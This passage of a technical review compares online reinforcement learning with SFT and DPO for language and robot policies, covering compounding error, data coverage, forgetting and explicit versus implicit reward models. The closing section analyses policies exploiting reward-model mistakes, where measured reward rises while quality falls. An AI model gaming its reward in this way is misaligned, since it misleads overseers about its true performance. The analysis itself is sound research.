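$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{PPO}}(\theta)+\beta(t)\,\mathbb{E}_{o}\Big[\mathrm{KL}\big(\pi_{\text{ref}}(\cdot\mid o)\,\|\,\pi_\theta(\cdot\mid o)\big)\Big].$$

Here $\mathcal{L}_{\text{PPO}}$ is the negative of PPO's usual objective, and $o$ is an image and instruction from the policy's own practice. The KL term reverses the order of the two policies used in RLHF, so the penalty is large when the policy gives little probability to a movement that the SFT policy favours. The weight $\beta(t)$ stays constant for the first 100,000 steps, then falls steadily to zero by step 300,000 and remains there, so the policy learns from reward alone from that point on.

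| Method | Online steps | Training conditions | Execution | Language | Vision | Average of all changes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SFT | 0 | 82% | 46% | 60% | 74% | 62% |
| PPO | 1 million | 75% | 67% | 62% | 65% | 64% |
| PPO started from the SFT policy | 1 million | 87% | 51% | 69% | 78% | 69% |
| PPO with cloning loss | 1 million | 91% | 74% | 73% | 74% | 74% |
| PPO with penalty towards SFT | 1 million | 93% | 79% | 76% | 76% | 77% |
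| PPO | 2 million | 92% | 82% | 75% | 76% | 77% |

PPO with the KL penalty matched the longer PPO run's average after half as many online steps. The better SFT policy removed most of PPO's lead on vision, scoring 74% compared with 76% for the longer PPO run, and its relative drop was smaller. It remained 36 points behind on execution, where PPO had its main advantage.

Starting PPO from the SFT policy worked less well. The resulting policy did better than plain PPO under training conditions after a million steps, but it reached only 51% on execution, compared with 67%. Poyarkov and colleagues suggest that RL has more trouble changing a policy that closely fits the demonstrations. The penalty avoids this problem because PPO starts from the less specialised model and the SFT policy guides it only for a limited time.

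The size of the saving is uncertain. Each result comes from only one or two training runs, and the penalty's strength had an irregular effect. An initial weight of 0.6 gave the 77% average, but a weight of 0.1 gave 52%, which is worse than the 64% from PPO with no penalty. This could as easily be due to chance differences between runs as to a real effect. The count of online steps also leaves out the effort of making the demonstrations, which is small with a motion planner in a simulator and much greater if people have to guide a physical robot.

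## Does training on the model's own samples explain the differences?

Training on the model's own samples explains much of online RL's lead on tasks like those in training, and much of its better retention of old abilities. There is far less evidence that it explains success in new environments. The experiments behind this explanation measure three outcomes: the score on the kind of task the policy trained on, the retention of earlier abilities, and the score in new environments. A policy can do well on one of these and poorly on another. For example, a policy that training has barely changed keeps its earlier abilities but has learned little that could transfer.

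### How an imitator's mistakes compound

Behavioural cloning trains only on states that the demonstrator reached. Suppose a clone makes a mistake with probability $\varepsilon$ at each step in such states. Suppose also that a mistake takes it into a situation missing from the demonstrations, where it acts wrongly for the rest of the rollout. Over $T$ steps, the expected number of wrong steps is

$$\sum_{t=1}^{T}\big[1-(1-\varepsilon)^t\big]\approx\frac{\varepsilon T^2}{2}\qquad\text{when }\varepsilon T\text{ is small.}$$

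The square appears because a longer task gives the policy more chances to make a first mistake and more steps to get wrong afterwards. A policy trained in the states its own mistakes lead to can recover. If it needs $k$ steps to recover from each mistake, it loses about $k\varepsilon T$ steps, which grows only in proportion to the task's length.

With one mistake per thousand steps, the clone loses 0.055 steps in a 10-step task and 4.9 in a 100-step task, about ninety times as many. A policy that recovers after three wrong steps loses 0.03 and 0.3 steps in the same tasks. If a new environment raises the error rate to one in a hundred, the clone loses 37 of the 100 steps and the other policy loses about 3. The last figure assumes that the policy can still recover in the new environment, which this calculation does not test.

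This benefit doesn't require a reward. *RL's Razor* (Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal, 2025) cites a 2011 result that on-policy learning can beat imitation of a fixed dataset even when the same expert supervises both. In on-policy learning, the learner acts and the expert supplies the correct action for each state the learner reaches.

Compounding error fits the robot-arm results well, since PPO's lead over imitation was largest when the object or the arm was out of place. It fits the Procgen results less well. In many games, the cloned policies played the training levels about as well as their teacher, so their mistakes cannot have compounded much there. They fell behind on new levels, where unfamiliar screens appear before the policy has made any mistake.

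### Answers that nobody rated

For DPO, the counterpart of an unvisited state is an answer missing from the preference data. Song, Swamy and colleagues (2024), in *The Importance of Online Data*, prove how much the data must contain for each method to come close to the best policy. They assume that annotators compare answers sampled from the reference policy. DPO then needs *global coverage*, which means that some constant $C_{\text{glo}}$ satisfies

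$$\frac{\pi(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)}\le C_{\text{glo}}\quad\text{for every policy }\pi\text{, prompt }x\text{ and answer }y.$$

In effect, the reference policy must give a reasonable probability to every possible answer, including nonsense. Online RLHF needs the ratio to stay below a constant $C_{\text{KL}}$ only for policies within a certain KL divergence of the reference policy. If $e$ is the mean squared error of the learned rewards on the reference policy's answers, the shortfall from the best policy is at most of the order of

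$$C_{\text{glo}}\sqrt{e}\ \text{ for DPO}\qquad\text{and}\qquad C_{\text{KL}}\sqrt{e}\ \text{ for online RLHF.}$$

$C_{\text{KL}}$ never exceeds $C_{\text{glo}}$ and can be far smaller.

Without global coverage, a policy can minimise DPO's loss while mostly giving an answer nobody has rated. In an example with three possible answers, the reference policy writes A and B about half the time each and almost never writes C, so nobody has rated C. Annotators prefer A to B 73% of the time, and $\beta=1$. DPO's loss is then lowest when A is 2.7 times as likely as B. Probabilities of 0.73, 0.27 and 0 for A, B and C achieve this, but so do 0.073, 0.027 and 0.9, which give the unrated answer 90% of the time.

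The problem would show up in online RLHF because the second policy would keep producing C during training. If the reference policy gives C a probability of one in a billion, the KL penalty subtracts about 20.6 from the reward each time the policy produces C. Training therefore makes C rare again unless the reward model scores it some 20 points above the other answers. Song and colleagues exclude that case by assuming that reward models give bounded scores.

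Their formal proof makes a more favourable assumption about DPO than this example does, namely that the rewards implied by the policy are almost exactly right for A and B. Even then, if $\beta=0.1$ and both rewards are too low by 0.05, the probabilities of A and B are multiplied by $e^{-0.5}\approx0.61$, leaving 39% for C.

The theorem describes what DPO's loss permits, but a real network may behave better. Answers share features, so what a network learns from rated answers can extend correctly to unrated ones. Song and colleagues prove that, in a linear model, DPO can make the best answer more likely even though it isn't in the data, while making every answer in the data less likely.

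They also tested a remedy, HyPO, which adds to DPO a KL penalty computed on fresh samples from the current policy. These samples are unlabelled, so they add no information about what people prefer. On Reddit summaries, HyPO raised the win rate of a 2.8-billion-parameter model from 44.4% with DPO to 50.5%, and reduced its KL divergence from the reference policy from 69 to 49. With Llama-3-8B, the length-adjusted win rate on AlpacaEval, whose prompts come from outside the training data, was 30.7% for HyPO, 28.4% for DPO and 26.0% before training. Fresh samples can therefore help even without labels, by showing where the policy has drifted. But PPO still has a higher win rate on the summaries, so this doesn't explain all of online RL's advantage. The theorem assumes that training and test prompts come from the same distribution, so it has no implications for prompts from a different one.

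### One preference dataset, used online and offline

The theory was partly a response to experiments at Google DeepMind. In *Understanding the performance gap between online and offline alignment algorithms*, Tang, Guo and colleagues (2024) asked why online training did better when both methods began with the same preference data. Their policies were small by current standards, mostly with 770 million parameters. A model with 11 billion parameters replaced human annotators, labelling the data and later judging the policies.

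Both methods used the IPO loss, a relative of DPO that pushes the difference between the two log-ratios towards a fixed target. The offline policy trained on the labelled pairs, while the online policy trained on pairs of its own new answers, ranked by a separate preference model fitted to the same labels.

Tang and colleagues compared the policies at equal KL divergence from the SFT policy. Otherwise, one method could look better only because it had trained for longer or with a weaker penalty. As the KL divergence grew, win rates first rose and then fell, because the policies began to exploit errors in what they were optimising. Online training generally had the higher win rate at a given KL divergence, and a higher peak on all four datasets, even though the researchers tried several settings for offline training and only one for online training.

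They then tested five possible explanations.

| Possible cause of the gap | Test | Result |
|---|---|---|
| The offline data cover too few answers | Train offline on every pair from the online run, in random order | Little improvement on three of the four datasets |
| The offline answers are poor | Train offline on pairs written by the final online policy | Only slightly better than the SFT policy |
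| Offline policies are worse at ranking answers | Compare ranking accuracy with win rate | Offline policies ranked the dataset's pairs better but wrote worse answers |
| The loss compares two answers | Use SFT on the better answer of each pair | The gap remained on most datasets |
| The policy is too small | Use policies with 3 and 11 billion parameters | The gap narrowed slowly |

None of the five explanations accounted for the whole gap between online and offline training. Offline training benefited most from data close to the policy it started from. Pairs with one answer from the SFT policy worked better than pairs from two later stages of the online run, even though the later answers were better. The order of the data also mattered, since shuffling the online data thoroughly hurt performance, though shuffling it slightly did not.

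The coverage explanation still holds in part. SFT on the better answer in each pair of the shuffled online data did about as well as online training. With larger policies, the shuffled data also closed more of the gap on two of the three datasets tested. The first test doesn't contradict Song and colleagues, because the online run covers only a small part of all possible answers. A policy trained offline on pairs from that run can still shift probability to answers that none of the pairs contain.

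All of this concerns performance on the training distribution. Tang and colleagues took their prompts from the training split and say they did not study generalisation to the test split.

### Fresh data or a different loss?

Lanchantin and colleagues compared offline, semi-online and online DPO with GRPO. They trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on mathematics problems with a verifier, and separately on user requests with a reward model. Even offline DPO used the starting model's own answers, so the runs differed in how out of date the answers became as the model changed.

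The first three columns of the table give accuracy in mathematics. The last two give scores on general requests, with GPT-4 as the judge for AlpacaEval and GPT-4o for Arena-Hard. As before, $s$ is the number of updates between refreshes.

| Training | Math500 | NuminaMath | AMC23 | AlpacaEval | Arena-Hard |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 47.4 | 33.9 | 23.7 | 27.3 | 27.8 |
| Offline DPO | 53.7 | 36.4 | 28.8 | 53.2 | 38.2 |
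| Semi-online DPO, $s=100$ | 58.9 | 39.3 | 35.1 | – | – |
| Semi-online DPO, $s=10$ | 57.2 | 39.4 | 31.4 | 81.6 | 43.0 |
| Semi-online DPO, $s=5$ | – | – | – | 78.7 | 49.8 |
| Online DPO, $s=1$ | 58.7 | 39.6 | 32.9 | 83.1 | 50.4 |
| GRPO | 58.1 | 38.8 | 33.6 | 75.2 | 54.3 |

Switching DPO to fresh data raised scores by 5.0 points on Math500, 29.9 on AlpacaEval and 12.2 on Arena-Hard. Replacing DPO with GRPO, still on fresh data, changed those scores by −0.6, −7.9 and +3.9. Fresh data therefore accounted for most of the improvement, and neither loss was consistently better.

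The data did not need to be completely fresh. In mathematics, refreshing the answers every 100 updates ($s=100$) worked as well as refreshing them at every update. For general requests, the same interval made training unstable. That training set had only 1,000 prompts, and 32 updates covered all of them.

DPO's reference policy stayed fixed in offline training, but in some of the semi-online and online runs the researchers updated it along with the model that generated the answers. Updating the reference lets the trained policy move further from its starting point, and this looser constraint may also explain part of the improvement. When the reference was not updated, online DPO's answers in mathematics could collapse to very short ones.

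These tests used new prompts, but mostly of the same kind as those in training. The result also may not hold for agents. When both methods trained on fresh rollouts in the ALFWorld experiment by Tian and colleagues, GRPO had an uncertain lead over DPO.

### Staying close to the starting model

Shenfeld and colleagues studied how training on a model's own samples affects its existing abilities. They trained Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct on mathematics, chemistry questions or tool use, and a robot policy on picking up a can. For each task they ran SFT and GRPO dozens of times with different settings, then compared models that had learned the new task equally well. As the new skill improved, scores on unrelated benchmarks hardly changed with GRPO but fell with SFT, most sharply after training on mathematics. The GRPO runs had no KL penalty, so an explicit penalty cannot explain the difference.

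The paper's proposed explanation is that online RL tends to find the solution closest to the starting model. Suppose a network must label a picture of a 4, and any even digit counts as correct. It starts with a probability of 0.4 for "4", 0.1 for "2" and 0.5 for odd digits. RL samples answers and reinforces the correct ones in proportion to how often they occur, which leads to 0.8 for "4" and 0.2 for "2". The KL divergence of this policy from the starting one is $\log 2\approx0.69$, the smallest possible for a policy that is always right. SFT on data that labels the picture "2" produces an equally accurate policy with a divergence of $\log 10\approx2.30$.

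Shenfeld and colleagues prove a general version for simple families of policies with right-or-wrong rewards. They also trained a small network on a task like this one and measured how much it forgot about classifying pictures of clothes. The best predictor of forgetting was

$$\mathbb{E}_{x\sim\text{new task}}\big[\mathrm{KL}\big(\pi_0(\cdot\mid x)\,\|\,\pi(\cdot\mid x)\big)\big],$$

where $\pi_0$ is the starting model. A curve fitted to this quantity explained 96% of the variation in forgetting, for SFT and RL together. Changes in the network's weights explained at most 58%. In the language models, KL divergence explained 71%. The two policies appear here in the opposite order from the theorem, but that order also predicted forgetting well in the small network, at 93%.

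The experiments also included SFT on labels chosen to minimise the KL divergence, and the resulting policy forgot even less than the RL policy. A fixed dataset can therefore limit forgetting as well as RL does if its answers are suitably chosen. SFT on the answers of an RL-trained model also matched RL's balance between learning and forgetting. Similarly, it matched RL's scores in new subjects when Hou and colleagues equalised the number of rollouts.

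Unlike SFT, RL trains on the model's own answers and learns from wrong answers as well as correct ones. To separate these two differences, Shenfeld and colleagues compared four methods on the chemistry questions. GRPO and a simpler online method that learns only from correct answers both caused little forgetting. SFT and SimPO, an offline preference objective that also uses wrong answers, both caused a lot. In this comparison, forgetting depended on the source of the answers rather than on whether the method used wrong ones. But SimPO's wrong answers came from another model and its correct ones from the SFT data, so the result may not apply to DPO on answers sampled from the initial policy.

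*Retaining by Doing* (2025) covers that intermediate case for SFT. Training on answers generated only by the initial model caused severe forgetting. Generating new answers at the start of each pass through the data could be enough to prevent most of it. This agrees with the semi-online DPO results, although the SFT experiment measured old abilities and the DPO experiment measured performance on the training task.

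### Tests from 2026

Later work supports the claim that online RL usually causes less forgetting than SFT, but not the claim that it causes little forgetting. In *GFT* (2026), SFT moved a small mathematics model furthest from its starting point and damaged its general reasoning most, while GRPO stayed closer and preserved more. In *Mechanistic origins of catastrophic forgetting* (2026), however, the RL model retained more of the earlier task than the SFT model even though its outputs had a larger KL divergence. It also kept more of the internal components that the original model had used. KL divergence therefore does not reliably predict forgetting in every setting.

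In *RL Forgets! Towards Continual Policy Optimization*, Luo, Wang and colleagues (2026) suggest that earlier tests were too easy because the models had probably already been trained on similar material. They trained Qwen3-VL-4B, which reads images and text, on five recent tasks in sequence. GSPO in the table is a method related to GRPO.

| Method | Average accuracy just after learning each task | Average accuracy after all five tasks |
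|---|---|---|
| SFT | 62.8 | 40.3 |
| GRPO | 59.3 | 48.5 |
| GRPO with KL penalty | 58.7 | 52.2 |
| GSPO | 70.1 | 55.9 |

SFT lost 22 points, and the RL methods lost between 6 and 14. The KL penalty seems to have helped here, but Luo and colleagues found no consistent benefit from it across three model sizes.

They attribute this to GRPO's penalty measuring KL divergence on prompts from the current task, while forgetting depends on how the policy changes on prompts from old tasks. A model learning to solve puzzles could stay close to its former behaviour on puzzles and still change how it reads medical images. They prove that if rewards range from 0 to 1, answers have at most $H$ tokens and the average KL divergence per token on the old task is $K$, the score on the old task falls by at most $\sqrt{HK/2}$. For $H=100$ and $K=0.0002$, this bound is 0.1. Divergence on the new task gives no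 such guarantee unless the tasks are similar.

Kumar, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *CFA*, found a more severe failure after training on a single task. They trained Qwen3-VL-2B with GRPO to answer questions about medical images. It reached 99.8% on that task, but its largest drop on ten other benchmarks was 67.4% relative to the starting model. Average scores in these experiments changed little because other benchmarks improved. SFT's largest drop was greater, at 78.8%. Picking the worst of ten benchmarks exaggerates noise, but noise could not plausibly produce a drop this large.

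A KL penalty on the medical prompts still left a worst drop of 36.0%. Penalising changes in the model's predictions on sequences of random tokens, which are unrelated to medicine or any benchmark, reduced it to 0.3%. This supports Luo and colleagues' view that a constraint on the new task alone is not enough. RL caused far less forgetting in four text-only models, so the mild forgetting that Shenfeld and colleagues found in language models may be typical of text models rather than of RL in general.

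*A Quantitative Characterization of Forgetting in Post-Training* (2026) shows theoretically why the training target matters, using a simple model with one component for old behaviour and one for new. SFT on new data alone reduces the weight of the old component to zero, even though the model could represent both. An objective like that of RL with a KL penalty can leave the old component almost unchanged. But the target of this second objective explicitly includes the old behaviour, so the analysis assumes part of what the experiments were meant to explain.

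Lou, Guo and colleagues (2026) found in *Overcoming Catastrophic Forgetting in Visual Continual Learning with Reinforcement Fine-Tuning* that on-policy rollouts with identical rewards could differ greatly in their KL divergence from the previous policy, and that this difference correlated strongly with forgetting. An ordinary reward does not favour the rollouts closer to the previous policy.

### Does closeness help in new environments?

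A benchmark outside the training tasks can measure either retention or transfer. If the starting model does well on it, a lower score after training indicates forgetting, and a higher score suggests that something learned in training has transferred. Shenfeld, Luo, Kumar and their colleagues used such benchmarks mainly to look for forgetting. Retention helps in a new environment that the starting model could already handle, but it doesn't give the model any new skills the environment requires.

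Lanchantin and colleagues tested transfer between different kinds of task, but only for online DPO. Training on mathematics raised the Arena-Hard score from 27.8 to 34.9, perhaps because some of the benchmark's prompts involve mathematics or code. Training on general requests lowered accuracy on Math500 from 47.4 to 35.0. Fresh samples did not prevent this loss, and it is unclear whether they reduced it, because the test included no offline or semi-online runs.

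For robots, *Simple Recipe Works* (2026) examined new environments as well as retention. Vision-language-action models that learned one task after another with online RL forgot little and generalised well to tasks they had not trained on. This depended on more than on-policy data. LoRA, which trains a small set of added weights and leaves the original ones fixed, and the large pretrained model were both needed too. Removing either one brought back severe forgetting, as did replacing RL with SFT.

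Cheng, Huang and colleagues (2026) made the broadest recent comparison for language models in *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning*. They trained Qwen3-14B-Base and Gemma-3-12B-IT on mathematics with GRPO and, separately, with SFT on a Qwen model's solutions, then tested them on programming, knowledge, planning and general tasks. GRPO improved mathematics in both models. On many of the other tasks, it raised one model's scores and lowered the other's, even though both trained on the same problems. SFT lowered Gemma's scores on all the other tasks. For Qwen, SFT raised scores on some knowledge and planning tasks and did better than GRPO on a graduate-level science test. The Qwen solutions probably suited Qwen better than Gemma.

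Cheng and colleagues explain these results with a simplified model in which a policy first chooses a strategy and then carries it out. Let $\mathcal{S}$ be the strategies that training favours on prompts similar to a new one, $\mathcal{M}$ the strategies that work on the new prompt, and $\pi_0$ the starting policy. After RL, the probability of choosing a strategy that works is

$$\frac{\pi_0(\mathcal{S}\cap\mathcal{M})}{\pi_0(\mathcal{S})}.$$

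Suppose the starting model uses algebra 50% of the time, systematic search 30% and a diagram 20%, and training in mathematics leaves only algebra and search, in the same ratio. If only search works on the new problem, the chance of choosing a working method rises from 0.3 to $0.3/0.8\approx0.38$. If only a diagram works, it falls from 0.2 to zero. The KL divergence from the starting model is $\log(1/0.8)\approx0.22$ in both cases, so closeness to the starting model cannot determine whether the policy succeeds on the new problem.

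The experiments fit this account loosely. Over 240 questions, the Qwen model used an average of 3.24 distinct approaches per question before RL and 2.66 after it, counted over the same number of answers. But 12.7% of its answers after RL used an approach that appeared in none of the starting model's 16 attempts at the same question, though those approaches may have been rare before training rather than absent. The BoxNet task is very different from the training problems, and the starting model seldom solved it. Training on mathematics raised success on BoxNet from 3.8% to 9.9% on a single attempt, and from 34% to 51% within 1,024 attempts. But on most mathematics tests, the trained models solved more problems on the first attempt and fewer within 1,024.

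## How does the reward model affect transfer?

A separate reward model can help a policy transfer if it scores unfamiliar answers more accurately than DPO's implicit reward does. Separate reward models are usually more accurate on new chat datasets and reworded answers, but in one large set of tests they were less accurate on mathematics and code. Online RL can also exploit a reward model's mistakes, which makes an inaccurate one harmful.

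The finished policy normally acts without the reward model, so the reward model can improve performance in new environments only through what the policy learned in training. The exception is when developers also use the reward model to choose among answers, as in best-of-16 sampling. During training, the reward model helps by ranking the policy's own answers, including answers to prompts that no annotator has labelled.

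### Is judging easier than generating?

It is puzzling that a reward model helps at all. It learns from the same preferences as DPO, and fitting a model to data can't add information about what people prefer. Swamy, Choudhury and colleagues (2025), in *All Roads Lead to Likelihood*, prove that RLHF and DPO reach the same policy under certain assumptions. The main one is that the reward models can represent exactly the same reward functions as the policies, where a policy $\pi$ represents the reward $\beta\log(\pi/\pi_{\text{ref}})$. Fitting a reward model to the preferences is then the same problem as DPO and has the same solution, $r=\beta\log(\pi_{\text{DPO}}/\pi_{\text{ref}})$. The best policy for this reward is

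$$\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)\,\exp\!\big(r(x,y)/\beta\big)=\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)\cdot\frac{\pi_{\text{DPO}}(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)}=\pi_{\text{DPO}}(y\mid x),$$

so RLHF takes a longer route to the same place. The proof also assumes perfect optimisation and a network that can represent the best DPO policy, but it holds for any amount of data.

Online training still performed better in practice. Swamy and colleagues trained Pythia language models to summarise Reddit posts, using DPO's loss both online and offline. In the online version, the policy wrote 25 summaries of each post, and the summaries with the highest and lowest reward-model scores became a new preference pair. Both versions used the same starting model, human preferences, settings and number of updates. With GPT-4o as the judge, the online policy's win rate was 10 to 12 points higher, and this lead stayed roughly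 constant across preference datasets of different sizes.

Their explanation is that judging is often simpler than generating, so a reward model can learn from fewer examples than a policy. For example, judging a route through a maze only requires checking that it reaches the exit without crossing a wall, whereas a policy must choose the right direction at every junction. RL then searches only among policies that are optimal for some simple reward, while DPO searches among all policies. The maze example also suggests that a reward model might transfer well, because the same check works in a new maze even if every correct turn is different.

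Swamy and colleagues tested this explanation by making judging and generating about equally hard. They first cut the summaries to two words, which makes generation much simpler. Online training then improved on offline DPO by about one percentage point at most. Next, they restored the normal length but replaced human preferences with ROUGE-L, a score that counts how many words of a human-written reference summary appear in the same order. Judging by this score requires knowing the reference, and anyone who knows it can generate a summary by copying it. Online training brought no improvement in this test.

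Both results fit the explanation, but the ROUGE-L result also has a simpler one. A reward model has no access to the reference summary for a post outside its training data, so it may have ranked new summaries poorly. Online training would then fail regardless of how hard judging is relative to generating.

Other experiments gave evidence against alternative explanations. Adding unlabelled posts nearly tripled the number of training prompts but hardly changed the win rate, so the benefit did not come from more samples alone. The added posts were of the same kind as the originals, so more varied prompts might still help. Reward models much smaller than the policy chose among its summaries nearly as well as larger reward models did, which suggests that judging summaries is fairly easy.

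Swamy and colleagues ran all of these experiments on Reddit posts. They use "out of distribution" to mean summaries written by a different policy, not posts on a different subject or from a different source. Their experiments therefore help to explain online RL's advantage in familiar environments, but the maze argument remains a hypothesis about new ones.

### How accurate is DPO's implicit reward?

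A DPO policy can also score answers. Its *implicit reward* for an answer is $\beta\log(\pi_\theta/\pi_{\text{ref}})$, which is positive if training has made the answer more likely. In the earlier blue-sky example, the log-ratios were +2 for the good answer and −1 for the bad one. With $\beta=0.1$, the implicit rewards are 0.2 and −0.1, so the policy ranks the pair correctly. Researchers can compare the implicit reward with an *explicit* reward model by counting how often each ranks the preferred answer higher.

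In *On the Limited Generalization Capability of the Implicit Reward Model*, Lin, Seto and colleagues (2024) trained explicit and implicit reward models on each of three preference datasets, using the 2B and 7B Gemma models and Mistral-7B. They tested each model on held-out pairs from its own dataset and on five other datasets of conversations, web answers and summaries. The two kinds did about equally well on the held-out pairs, where the explicit model was ahead in 52% of experiments, but the explicit model was ahead in more than 90% of experiments on the other datasets. The paper reports that the implicit model's accuracy dropped by 3% on average and 7% at most, apparently relative to the explicit model.

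These datasets differ in both their prompts and their answers, so Lin and colleagues also tested each change separately, using the smaller Gemma model. In one test, they trained on Reddit summaries and tested on news summaries labelled by the same annotators. In another, they kept the prompts but took the answers from a different language model. The explicit reward model did better in both tests.

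Even a three-point deficit could add up when a policy trains on the rankings repeatedly. The researchers tested this by training a Gemma policy with several rounds of DPO on its own answers to prompts from outside the reward model's training set. One version ranked the answers with an explicit reward model, and the other used the implicit reward of the first DPO policy. The table gives the length-adjusted win rates against GPT-4 on AlpacaEval.

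| Source of rankings | Before training | After offline DPO | First round | Second round |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Explicit reward model | 5.88 | 10.09 | 13.56 | 13.86 |
| Implicit reward | 5.88 | 10.09 | 11.02 | 11.13 |

Fresh samples improved the policy by nearly four points with the explicit reward model, but by only one point with the implicit reward. This is the most direct evidence here that a better reward model produces a better policy on new prompts. However, the result comes from one small model, and most of the improvement came in the first round.

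### Why the wording of an answer matters

Razin, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *Why is Your Language Model a Poor Implicit Reward Model?*, trace the difference to how each kind of reward uses the words of an answer. An explicit reward model turns the prompt and answer into a list of numbers, $\phi(x,y)$, that tends to reflect their meaning, and computes the reward from it. If $\phi$ stays fixed, an update on a pair $(y_w,y_l)$ changes the reward of some other answer $\bar y$ to a prompt $\bar x$ in proportion to

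$$\phi(\bar x,\bar y)\cdot\big[\phi(x,y_w)-\phi(x,y_l)\big].$$

An answer that resembles the preferred one in meaning therefore gains reward even if it shares no words with it.

The implicit reward depends on the probabilities of particular tokens, and raising one probability lowers others. Training that makes "I agree" more likely may make "That's my view too" less likely, and training against "I disagree" may make other ways of disagreeing more likely. The update can therefore lower the reward of a good answer because its wording differs from the preferred answer in the training data.

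In a small test of this, the researchers trained both kinds of reward on four answers that expressed agreement and four that expressed disagreement, with agreement preferred. Both ranked the original answers perfectly. On paraphrases, the explicit models were still always right, while the implicit rewards were right only about 2% of the time. Guessing would be right 50% of the time, so the implicit rewards ranked almost all of the paraphrases backwards. This training set was extreme, and the effect was much weaker with ordinary preference data.

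The next table shows accuracy on such data, averaged over six language models with 1 to 8 billion parameters. After chat training, the rewording tests used paraphrases and translations into French and Spanish. After mathematics training, the corresponding test was a second set of mathematics problems.

| Training data | Test | Explicit | Implicit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chat | Same dataset | 75.2% | 64.6% |
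| Chat | Reworded or translated answers | 66.5% | 60.2% |
| Chat | Mathematics and code | 62.1% | 72.0% |
| Mathematics | Same dataset | 97.1% | 97.2% |
| Mathematics | Different mathematics dataset | 98.8% | 51.5% |
| Mathematics | Chat and code | 50.5% | 51.7% |

The explicit models did better with new wording, but after training on chat, the implicit rewards were ten points more accurate on mathematics and code. Compared with their accuracy on familiar data, the explicit models lost 13 points and the implicit rewards gained 7. Razin and colleagues leave the reason open. After training on mathematics, neither kind did much better than guessing on chat and code.

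Lin and colleagues found instead that the explicit reward model had the advantage when they moved from Reddit to news summaries. The kind of shift may explain the disagreement. Good summaries of Reddit posts and news articles have similar qualities, so a reward model that has learned to recognise those qualities in one can apply what it learned to the other. Chat preferences are less useful for judging whether a proof is correct. The explicit model's advantage may therefore be limited to new environments where the standard for a good answer stays roughly the same.

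Razin and colleagues also dispute one possible explanation for the implicit reward's lower accuracy, that DPO has to learn to generate answers as well as judge them. They prove that a policy can rank every correct answer above every incorrect one by a margin $\delta$ while its chance of producing a correct answer grows by a factor of at most $e^{\delta/\beta}$. With $\beta=0.1$ and a margin of 0.3, this factor is about 20, so a policy that started with a one-in-a-billion chance of producing a correct answer could learn to rank answers perfectly and still have a chance of at most about 20 in a billion.

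Razin and colleagues confirmed this with a puzzle that asks for a closed route visiting every point in a network once, which is easy to check but hard to find. The implicit reward picked the valid route 99.3% of the time, compared with 98.0% for the explicit model, yet the policy behind the implicit reward produced no valid routes. Swamy and colleagues' explanation can still hold for the quality of the *policies*, as Razin and colleagues acknowledge. A policy that judges routes well but can't generate them can still improve through RL.

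### When should RLHF, DPO or online DPO win?

In *Understanding the Performance Gap in Preference Learning*, Shi, Song and colleagues (2026) analyse preference learning when the networks cannot represent the true reward or the best policy. They assume unlimited preference data and perfect optimisation, and measure a policy by its true reward minus the KL penalty.

| | Reward model can represent the true reward | Reward model cannot |
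|---|---|---|
| **Policy network can represent the best policy** | RLHF and DPO are both optimal | DPO is optimal; RLHF may be worse |
| **Policy network cannot** | RLHF finds the best available policy; DPO and online DPO may be worse | Either may win |

In the top right cell, RLHF optimises the policy for a faulty reward, while DPO avoids this problem by learning directly from the preferences. This case is realistic because reward models are often smaller than policies. For example, InstructGPT's reward model had 6 billion parameters, while its largest policy had 175 billion. In the bottom left cell, RLHF has the true reward, so it can find the best policy that the network can represent. DPO finds the policy that best fits the preference pairs, which may be a different one.

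The bottom right cell includes the case Swamy and colleagues studied, where reward models and policies represent the same functions. If none of these functions is exactly right, RLHF and offline DPO are equally good, but online DPO can beat both. Here online DPO gets true preferences for its new answers, whereas in the Reddit experiments it got labels from a reward model. New human judgements can therefore correct errors that new answers alone would not.

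With limited data, RLHF has a further advantage if the true reward is simple. Suppose that it depends on only $k$ of $d$ features of an answer. Shi and colleagues construct a task with two-token answers in which the squared error of the learned reward, after $n$ comparisons, is of the order of

$$\frac{k\log d}{n}\ \text{ for a reward model}\qquad\text{and}\qquad\frac{d}{n}\ \text{ for DPO.}$$

When only $k = 10$ of $d = 1{,}000$ features matter, the reward model's error is about 14 times smaller than DPO's, ignoring constants. DPO doesn't benefit from having so few relevant features because the probability of the first token has to reflect everything that might follow it. However, the method needed to achieve the reward model's rate is usually too slow to run. The practical alternative has a bound of $\sqrt{k\log d/n}$, which in this example is better than DPO's only when $n$, the number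 of comparisons, is below about 14,500.

Experiments with a 774-million-parameter GPT-2 model matched the predictions. RLHF beat DPO when the researchers froze half of the policy network, but did worse than DPO when they froze most of the reward model instead. In tests with 1,000 to 9,000 comparisons, the explicit reward model was more accurate than the implicit one when data were scarce.

The theory assumes that training and test prompts come from the same distribution, so it makes no direct prediction about new environments. But its general lesson is that the method with the more accurate reward tends to produce the better policy. A developer who expects a particular shift could therefore test both kinds of reward on a few hundred labelled pairs from the new domain before choosing a method. The results from Razin and colleagues suggest that which kind is more accurate will differ between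 domains.

### Exploiting a reward model's mistakes

Online RL searches for answers that the reward model scores highly, and some of those high scores are mistakes. According to Lin and colleagues, this happens because the reward model learns from a fixed set of preferences, and the policy then moves towards answers unlike those in the set. Further training can then make the policy worse while its measured reward rises.

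A small error in the reward model can have a large effect on the policy. Suppose the reference policy gives a certain kind of bad answer once in a thousand attempts, and the reward model mistakenly scores it one point above all other answers, which score equally. With a KL penalty of strength $\beta$, the optimal policy multiplies the odds of the bad answer by $e^{1/\beta}$. It gives the bad answer 96% of the time when $\beta=0.1$, but less than 1% of the time when $\beta=0.5$. A stronger penalty can therefore reduce the effect of this error, but it also limits what the policy can learn from correct scores.

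One of RLHF's main attractions for transfer is that it can train on extra prompts that annotators never covered, but the reward model's scores are least reliable on those prompts. DPO doesn't optimise against a reward model's errors, although its loss can also move probability to answers that nobody has rated, as the coverage theorem shows. If a policy trained with online RL encounters the new environment only after training, it can't learn to exploit reward errors there, but it may keep habits that it learned by exploiting errors elsewhere.

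### Is offline RL more robust to a wrong reward?

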